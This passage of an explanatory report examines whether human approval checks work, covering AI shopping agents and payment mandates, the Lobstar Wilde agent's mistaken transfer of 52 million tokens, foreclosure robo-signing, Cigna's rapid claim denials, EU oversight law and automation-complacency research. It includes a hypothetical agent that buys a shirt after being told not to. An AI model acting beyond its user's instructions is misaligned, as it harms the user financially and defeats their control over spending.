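Some companies don't want agents as customers. Constantin reports that United Airlines plans to block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site. Shops that welcome agents may also turn them away by accident. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that retailers whose defences were set up to stop automated purchases must now distinguish wanted bots from unwanted ones. A shop can therefore block a purchase that the user has approved, but its fraud filter checks for signs of theft, not for signs that the agent misunderstood its instructions.

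### The Lobstar Wilde transfer, February 2026

The best-known mistake by an agent with its own money involved a gift of cryptocurrency. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an experimental agent called Lobstar Wilde a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000. The aim was to turn the money into $1m, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and sent its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of these tokens to people who begged for money online.

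Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the loss in detail in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A software error made the agent's session impossible to reload, so he started a new one. The agent read its old conversations and relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but not that it already owned 52 million of them. When someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterward. It treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent it all.

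Pash describes no limit on the size of a transfer and no step at which he had to approve one. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have allowed the intended gift and stopped the actual one, which was more than 1,000 times larger at his valuation. An approval prompt might also have worked, depending on what it displayed. If it showed only "52 million tokens", someone would have needed to know that $300 bought about 36,000 tokens, at the price SolanaFloor used, to spot the mistake. The mistake would have been much harder to miss if the prompt had shown the value in dollars.

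Accounts of the sum differ widely:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pash's estimate | about $450,000 |
| SolanaFloor's value at the time of the transfer | about $441,000 |
| DEXTools' value "on paper" | about $250,000 |
| What the recipient reportedly got by selling | about $40,000 |
| SolanaFloor's value for the same tokens later | almost $550,000 |

MEXC's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000* (2026), a repost of a news report, and DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* both give a figure of $250,000. The higher figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price, and a days-old token's price can change greatly within hours. SolanaFloor suggests that the recipient, who sold within about fifteen minutes, found too few buyers to get the full price. The $40,000 is the best guide to what the tokens would fetch in a quick sale. Pash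 hadn't paid for most of them, and trading fees from the publicity later helped raise the wallet's value to more than $300,000.

Pash at first kept the agent away from money and other people. He stopped, he writes, because "harmless is boring and I got bored." He also writes that people who build agents want to move fast, but his stated reason was to make the experiment more interesting, not to save time on approving payments.

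### Do users remove the confirmation when they can?

There is much less evidence on this than on coding agents. Technical specifications describe how approvals work but not how often people remove them, so that data would have to come from the operators' own records. ChatGPT Wallet has no removal rate to measure because its users can't remove the check. Fortune (2026) reported in April that relatively few people had started using agents for purchases of any kind.

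Mastercard reports that only one in ten consumers is willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own. That suggests little demand for removing the confirmation, but the figure reflects what people say about a product most of them have never used. Shoppers may become more relaxed after a few dozen uneventful purchases, as experienced users of Claude Code seem to have done. To learn how shoppers actually behave, researchers would need companies to publish how many purchases users authorise in advance, how many final baskets they refuse, and how many they later regret approving.

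### Signed limits against repeated clicks

Supporters of mandates don't regard advance permission as a weaker safeguard. AP2's designers argue that payments should rest on proof of what the user authorised, not on a language model's interpretation of a conversation. Mastercard sees the decisive challenge as turning the user's intent into limits that software can enforce before money moves. Software can check every purchase equally strictly, whereas people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

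Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, is more sceptical. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access to the shop that the user granted weeks earlier. The shop has a record of a valid order, the payment service of a valid charge and the agent's provider of the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, even though the user did not want the purchase.

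AP2 keeps records and also requires the merchant to check the mandate before completing the sale. If the shop required a mandate, it would have to refuse the order, since the user never signed one for a shirt. But a shop that accepts any order from a logged-in account wouldn't ask for one. Luitel wants the same kind of check at the point where the money moves, so part of the disagreement is about how many companies will carry out that check.

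In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs the mandate in place of the user. The signed mandate then proves only what that company recorded as the user's approval, and the signature is valid even if the company's screen misled the user.

Even a perfectly enforced limit can't stop an unwanted purchase that falls within it. If the list of acceptable tickets includes the wrong night, the agent can buy two for that night and satisfy every condition. A person looking at the final basket might notice the date. So whether limits or confirmations prevent more loss depends on whether the agent makes small mistakes often or large ones rarely.

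Suppose an agent makes two unwanted $50 purchases a year and tries to spend $20,000 by mistake once every ten years. Suppose also that users who confirm each purchase catch 60% of mistakes, which is about how often people blocked unwanted actions in the experiment with email, travel and shopping.

| Safeguard | Average yearly loss from small mistakes | Average yearly loss from the large mistake | Total |
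|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $2,000 | $2,100 |
| Confirming each purchase | $40 | $800 | $840 |
| A limit of $200 per purchase | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Both | $40 | $0 | $40 |

With these numbers, the limit prevents far more loss than the confirmations, and adding the confirmations saves another $60 a year. If the agent never made the large mistake, confirmations would prevent more loss than the limit. So the supporters have a good case for limits as protection against disasters, but a weaker one for letting limits replace a check of the final basket, especially when the purchase is expensive and the user can't return it.

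### Who bears the loss?

US law limits what a credit card holder owes for unauthorised use to $50. But use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. If a customer gives someone else access to a debit card or bank account, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Congress wrote both rules in the 1970s with people in mind, and it isn't clear how they apply to software. A user who connects a card to an agent has arguably given it apparent authority, and may have to pay for what the agent buys.

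Ordinary card disputes offer limited help when an agent buys the wrong thing. Constantin reports that ChatGPT Wallet users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but a shirt that the agent bought against instructions may not be defective. If the user does win a dispute, the agent's maker may not be the one who pays, because OpenAI's specification for delegated payments leaves refunds and disputed charges to the merchant and its payment firm. This gives merchants a reason to check with the user when an order looks odd, which partly offsets their fear of losing the sale.

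American Express plans to cover charges that result from an agent's error. The agent must be registered, and it must have sent American Express the purchase intent that the customer approved. The customer must first try to return the item where possible. American Express may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A claim over a ticket that cost more than $1,000 would probably qualify, but one over whether row 30 is near the main stage might not.

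In Europe, an open mandate may not satisfy the rules on strong customer authentication (SCA), because it can leave the amount and payee undecided. The payment firm could then be liable if the payment counts as unauthorised. Cryptocurrency payments usually have no bank or card network that can reverse them, so the wallet's owner bears the loss unless the recipient returns the money.

AP2's records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but Luitel notes that the protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. According to Luitel, the bill would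 not expressly require companies to link their records, so a user could still face three accurate accounts of the same purchase and have no proof of what they had authorised.

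## Does a legal duty to have a person decide produce real review?

People who shop through AI agents can often choose whether to confirm each purchase. But a law or contract may require a person to examine the case when a US lender asks a court to let it foreclose on a home, or when a health insurer refuses a claim as medically unnecessary. In two well-documented episodes, companies had people sign off but gave them almost no time to examine the cases.

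### Sworn statements signed unread

The federal housing department (HUD) counts 23 US states and jurisdictions where a lender must go to court to foreclose. An employee typically swears in a written statement, called an affidavit, that the lender holds the mortgage and that the borrower is behind on payments. Judges routinely decide these cases on the documents alone, without a trial, so if the employee hasn't checked the facts, quite possibly nobody has.

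Signing such statements without checking them, known as "robo-signing", became a national scandal in 2010. Jeffrey Stephan led the team that prepared foreclosure documents at GMAC Mortgage, which became Ally Financial that year. In *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that his staff brought him 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. In an eight-hour day, he had at most 72 seconds for each document, even if he took no breaks and did nothing else, and he also supervised 14 people.

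Stephan testified that he compared affidavits with the company's computer system before signing, but that his staff did not verify the contents. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) drew on this deposition and an earlier one, and concluded that he routinely signed without reviewing the supporting documents. Seventy-two seconds might be enough to compare a figure with a screen, but hardly enough to check how the lender calculated it.

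Other signers had similar workloads. Wells Fargo employees told the inspector general that they signed up to 600 documents a day, and notaries, who are supposed to watch each person sign, stamped up to 1,000 a day. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* reports that one Bank of America manager signed 67,908 documents in two years. The table assumes eight-hour days and 250 working days a year.

| Who | Reported volume | Most time available for each document |
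|---|---|---|
| Stephan at Ally | 400 a day | 72 seconds |
| Wells Fargo signers | Up to 600 a day | 48 seconds |
| Wells Fargo notaries | Up to 1,000 a day | 29 seconds |
| Bank of America manager | 67,908 in two years | 3.5 minutes |

These times are upper limits, and people could have spent much less. An employee of OneWest Bank testified that she spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. But the Bank of America manager would have had time to check each document quickly, so a huge total doesn't by itself prove that nobody read anything.

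### The manager who tried reading them

The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) provides the best evidence on why people didn't read the affidavits. Signers had told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload. In March 2008, management responded by cutting the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Signers received their documents at 9 a.m., had to finish by noon, and were encouraged by email to set aside 30 minutes a day for signing. They often had more than 100 to sign, which left less than 18 seconds for each if they took 30 minutes.

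One mid-level manager then started a two-week study to show how many people the job required, in which she and her staff read and verified each affidavit before signing it. Within days, senior managers noticed the backlog and told her to go back to signing without reading.

Goldman Sachs staff had pressed the F3 key because they couldn't keep up with the requests. Wells Fargo's managers went further and stopped someone who was carrying out the review. This is very clear evidence that a company preferred speed to a safeguard, although it comes from the auditors' account of interviews, and they did not show Wells Fargo a draft for comment. Wells Fargo's lawyers and managers sat in on many of those interviews, which would, if anything, have discouraged staff from admitting to bad practices.

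More time alone might not have been enough. Wells Fargo gave some signers the title "vice president of loan documentation" only so that they could sign. One had previously worked in a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and most said they had no relevant education or experience. They received no training until October 2010, after the scandal broke. Their situation closely fits Baum and Laux's point that a person can hold a place in the causal chain without the capacity to use it.

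### The banks' replies and the settlements

Ally suspended evictions in the 23 states in September 2010, citing a procedural error, and said the next month that it had found no inappropriate foreclosures. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that his bank was not evicting people who deserved to keep their homes. GMAC also defended the documents Stephan had signed to transfer mortgages from one owner to another. A spokeswoman told ProPublica that the signer needed the authority to sign but no knowledge of the facts. That defence doesn't apply to affidavits, in which the signer swears to know the facts.

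The auditors' findings at JPMorgan make the banks' assurances hard to rely on. According to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*, the auditors reviewed 36 foreclosure cases and found records of the amount owed in only four, and in three of those the amount was wrong. Four cases are far too few to estimate an error rate. Even if the banks foreclosed only on people in default, as they said, they could still have given courts affidavits that misstated the debt.

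In February 2012, the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25bn settlement with Ally, Wells Fargo and three other mortgage companies, which a federal court approved that spring. Bank regulators had separately ordered companies to pay for independent reviews of individual foreclosure files. Those reviews went more slowly than expected, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review*, and regulators replaced them at 15 of the 16 companies with a payment scheme. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review Final Report* (2019) puts the cash payments at about $3.9bn for 4.4 million borrowers, an average of $886. Like the mortgage companies, the regulators gave up examining cases one by one because it took too long, although their aim was to pay borrowers sooner rather than to take their homes.

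### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each test or treatment, the system had a list of the diagnoses Cigna considered acceptable. If a doctor billed for a test for a patient whose diagnosis wasn't on that test's list, the software flagged the claim. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, then signed the denial.

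In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in that time. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each. A former Cigna doctor said that denying a batch of 50 took 10 seconds, and former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files.

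Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of Dopke's denials. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. He then asked for an outside review. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

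Money seems to have mattered more than speed here. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost about as much, so Cigna had simply paid for them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4m, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing all of those claims would have cost about $3.6m, so refusing them was worthwhile only if nobody examined them individually.

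Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies the claim. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims the system approved, so a denial rate can't be calculated from the 300,000 denials.

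Doctors also felt rushed when they did open the file. In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do the cases well in that time.

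### What the court has decided about PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and California law allows only a licensed doctor or a competent health professional to refuse care on those grounds. Cigna argued that it had complied with both the plans and the law because its doctors used PxDx to approve or deny claims.

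Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that the plan's plain language conflicted with reading it to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." On the California law, he reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

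At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the conduct they describe would break the law. Drozd therefore did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had failed to review claims. He also threw out the PxDx complaints of three of the six plaintiffs because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the system had not handled their claims. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides were still questioning witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

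If the allegations hold up, the ruling supports a strict reading of a duty to have a person decide, under which a signature counts only if the signer had a real chance to disagree. But the ruling came more than a decade after Cigna adopted the system, and the case began only after internal documents reached reporters. The letter Van Terheyden received had a doctor's signature but didn't disclose how little time the doctor had spent.

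### When European law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

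Under guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22's rule on "solely" automated decisions just by adding an employee who clicks "approve". The decision still falls under Article 22 if that person routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. On the facts that ProPublica reported, Cigna's signatures would probably fail that test.

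The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, calling the details a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't have explained it.

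The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one, but "draws strongly" is difficult to measure. How often a loan officer follows the score isn't enough evidence, just as a high approval rate doesn't show that a developer ignores permission prompts. A court would have to look at what the officer saw, how long they took and whether they could refuse.

Where Article 22 allows automated decisions, its main protection is a human review after the person objects, and many people never object. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look at the other 285,000 again.

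### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further and tells companies what a human overseer must be able to do. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit or sort job applications. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the law calls "automation bias"
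- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Wells Fargo's untrained vice presidents would not have met that standard.

Article 14 acknowledges, unusually for a law, that the safeguard it requires may fail because people trust the machine too much. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this tendency, and experiments on over-reliance give reason to doubt that awareness is enough. The article sets no minimum time per case and no detection rate. For most systems it doesn't require a person to approve each output, so an overseer with a working stop button may satisfy it. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such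 as matching faces from a camera against a watchlist. In general, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. The second check will add little, though, if both people share a false belief, as the Revlon reviewers did.

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, including credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, it may not cover systems like PxDx, because the act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and a list matching tests to diagnoses seems close to that. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

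### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. He examined 41 policies that do so. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. The research Green reviews suggests that people mostly can't, since they follow bad recommendations and override good ones.

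Green also concludes that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system then harms someone, its makers and the agency that bought it can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. He would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. That justification would go through public review before the agency could use the system.

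The two American cases support his second conclusion better than his first. A doctor's signature made a list's output look like a medical judgement, and an affidavit made it look to a judge as though someone knew the facts. In both cases, the appearance of review probably helped the practice last for years. But neither case shows that people were unable to do the review. The Wells Fargo manager's team was reading and verifying affidavits until her superiors stopped it, and van Terheyden's outside reviewer reached the right answer once he had the medical record. The reviewers lacked time, information or permission, which an employer can provide.

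### Reviewers who improved the outcome

Defenders of human review can also point out that a duty to decide gives people something to enforce. Lawyers could question Stephan under oath because he had sworn to facts he hadn't checked. Drozd's ruling rests on Cigna's promise that a medical director would decide. If the plan had promised only a decision by software, the patients would have had a much weaker case. None of this helped borrowers or patients at the time, but it led the mortgage companies to make payments and change their practices, and it may yet lead Cigna to do the same.

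There is also evidence of reviewers catching a machine's mistakes in everyday work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child abuse hotline use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined their decisions after a technical fault caused the system to display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call and the family's records, which gave them a way to notice that something didn't fit, whereas Stephan sometimes received an affidavit with nothing attached.

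Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions at the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it selected for investigation would have been 20%. With staff making the decisions, it was 9%. The effect on accuracy was less clear. These were also trained staff in a single county who handled each report individually, whereas Cigna's system was designed to avoid individual review.

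## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

The hotline staff in Allegheny County often noticed when the computer displayed a wrong score, while Stephan and the Wells Fargo signers hardly had time to notice anything. But even a reviewer with enough time and information can stop checking because the machine has been right so often. Psychologists have studied this since at least the early 1980s, mostly with pilots and factory operators in mind.

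### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it is usually right. NASA's manual for classifying pilots' incident reports defined complacency more harshly, as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*). Researchers still disagree about whether the definition should include "unjustified", since someone who checks a reliable machine less often may be using their time well.

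Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, even though other evidence is available. If the finance manager approves the £40,000 transfer without opening it, because the software has never prepared a bad payment, the manager is being complacent. The manager shows automation bias by opening the transfer, seeing that the account number changed last week, and approving it anyway because the software labels it "low risk". Making the manager open every payment might help with complacency, but not with automation bias.

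In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. They count two kinds of error as automation bias: acting on bad advice, and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. In the second case, the person may simply not have been looking.

### The flight simulation

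*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the founding experiment as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. The 1992 report describes 24 adults who did three tasks at once on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of the tanks at the right level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges for faults.

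When a gauge's pointer drifted away from the centre, the software normally lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault, and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had to notice the pointer and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, and the groups differed in how many the software caught:

| Software's reliability | Faults it missed per block | How well people caught the missed faults |
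|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 2 of 16 | Detection stayed low |
| Constant, 56.25% | 7 of 16 | Detection stayed low |
| Alternating between the two every ten minutes | 2 or 7 of 16 | Above 80% after the fourth block |

The difference between constant and alternating reliability could have been chance in the first ten-minute block, but it was statistically significant in all eleven later blocks. More practice at catching failures doesn't explain the difference, because over the first ten blocks each person with alternating reliability faced 45 faults that the machine missed, which was also the average for people with constant reliability.

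The software in the middle row missed 7 faults out of 16, so it was not "usually right" in any useful sense. Surprisingly, people supervised it no better than software that missed 2. With 24 people divided among the conditions, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest difference, but the result suggests that people stop checking a machine partly because it behaves consistently, not only because it performs well. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view as long as it behaves the same way.

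The simulation also made it hard for participants to revise a settled view of the software. The pointer jumped back to the centre as soon as they caught a fault, but it also returned by itself after ten seconds if they missed it. A person who rarely looked at the gauges would see few failures and could go on believing that the software was working well. The same can happen to a developer who approves a bad command that causes no visible damage until weeks later.

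For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the software's fault detection, leaving participants to catch all 16 faults per block. Those who had worked with constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but fewer than those who had worked with alternating reliability.

The sessions had a fixed length, so participants couldn't finish early by ignoring the gauges. People can therefore stop checking even when it doesn't save them time overall. However, the researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, while also asking them to catch whatever the software missed. Employers give much the same instruction when they tell staff to concentrate on their other work and keep an eye on the machine.

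### Competing tasks, experts and training

Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This is strong evidence that competing tasks are a large part of why people stop checking. Pressure for speed also plays an indirect role, because a firm that uses automation to give each employee more work creates competing tasks, even if it never tells anyone to hurry an approval.

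Unlike a gauge, a permission prompt stops the agent until the developer answers. That should keep the developer from missing the request, but not from answering it while thinking about something else. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had to answer each prompt and still approved most of the planted commands.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it. They also found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This suggests that the awareness Article 14 of the EU's AI Act asks of overseers may not prevent the bias either.

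"Cannot be prevented" may be too strong if it means that nothing changes how often people follow bad advice. The hotline staff sometimes resisted bad advice, and they had other information to compare with the score. People who are warned about the machine still need another way to tell when it is wrong.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Complacency concerns how often people look, but even people who do look miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the volunteers searched about 2,000 pictures in which targets were very rare and a few hundred in which half contained one. When targets were rare, the volunteers missed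 a significantly larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

This combination suggests that people change how much evidence they need before they report a target. An ambiguous shape is worth reporting if half the pictures contain a tool, but it is probably harmless if only one or two in a hundred do. Wolfe's group considers this shift an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

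The effect also appears in professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave radiologists 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer. They also slipped the same cases into the hospital's ordinary screening work over many months, with the radiologists' consent. There, cancer was rare, and radiologists missed about 30% of the 50 cancers, more than double the share they missed when half the X-rays showed cancer.

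The radiologists may also have concentrated harder when they knew they were reading a special set of cases, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. The laboratory experiment makes rarity a more convincing explanation, because the volunteers knew they were in a study in both conditions. The review suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the errors in breast screening. That estimate relies heavily on this one comparison of radiologists' readings, which used fairly subtle cancers.

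Newly trained airport screeners showed a similar effect. They searched five sets of images, and banned objects were common only in the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that they did better on that set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, when banned objects were rare again. Practice alone could explain some of the carry-over, since the fifth set came last, but the result suggests that practice works better when people find things.

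Even a reviewer who regularly finds dangerous items may miss an unusual kind. Players of an airport security game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players expected the rarest items less and also had less chance to learn what they looked like, and both contributed to the gap. A code reviewer has both problems with a kind of attack they have never seen.

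Some misses happen because responding has become a habit. If nearly every picture is empty, people press the same key again and again, and may press it before they have finished looking. One team found that the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* recounts later studies in which this option helped only marginally when the search was difficult. So a person who approves an obviously destructive command by reflex might catch the mistake a second later, but someone who never understood the command probably wouldn't.

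Not every study finds that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such difference, even among novices, though the researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare, and that most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

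All this means that a person's checks become less effective as the machine improves, although the overall result may still be better. Suppose an agent proposes 10 dangerous commands in every 1,000 and a reviewer misses 15% of them, so that 1.5 get through. A better agent proposes only 1 in 1,000, and the reviewer now misses 30%:

| Dangerous commands per 1,000 | Reviewer misses | Reviewer stops | Get through |
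|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The reviewer's worse performance offsets only a little of the improvement. But the reviewer now reads about 1,430 commands for each dangerous one they stop, up from about 118, so a developer might understandably conclude that the prompts are a waste of time.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) anticipated this problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. In her account, designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks designers couldn't work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails.

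People stop checking partly because their skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after years of watching the controls, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly, as an inexperienced one would. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

The operator also lacks a feel for what the process has just been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time. The computer may also have hidden the problem. If a tank leaks slowly, for example, an automatic controller can keep the level steady by pumping in more liquid, so the gauge looks normal until the pump can't keep up.

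In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman's group found no such decline over a short period. People handed one task to the computer for ten minutes and did no worse when they took it back. But a ten-minute break is weak evidence about a skill that someone hasn't used for a year. The same participants had trouble supervising the automated task. When asked afterward about small errors the computer had made, they reported half of those in the joystick task and only a quarter of those in the more complex fuel task, although they may have noticed some and forgotten them.

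Watching for failures is hard even for someone with fresh skills. Bainbridge, citing research from 1950, says that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone who clicks "approve" all day can likewise do it without noticing what they are approving.

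Sharpe (2025) goes further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing that nobody can stay perfectly vigilant continuously, whatever their expertise or motivation, and that even elite soldiers and experienced meditators have lapses. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't show that people perform badly whenever they watch something for long. The participants who watched only the gauges did well in half-hour sessions, though they had a failure to catch every few minutes, while a plant operator may wait months for one.

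Bainbridge thinks the most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer decides faster, using more factors and more precise criteria, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls checking such decisions an impossible task. Her view may be too bleak when checking is much easier than deciding. For example, a person doesn't need to know how a coding agent works to see that it shouldn't delete a customer database. But her description fits the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, in which the available checks had left people with the mistakes that were hardest to see.

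Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also worries that the first generation of automated plants relies on people who learned to run them by hand, and that their successors will never acquire those skills. Much of this is argued from industrial experience rather than measurement. The paper's best example comes from a single plant, where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Those operators were bypassing the automation rather than the human check, and presumably weren't trying to save themselves work.

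### When checking less makes sense

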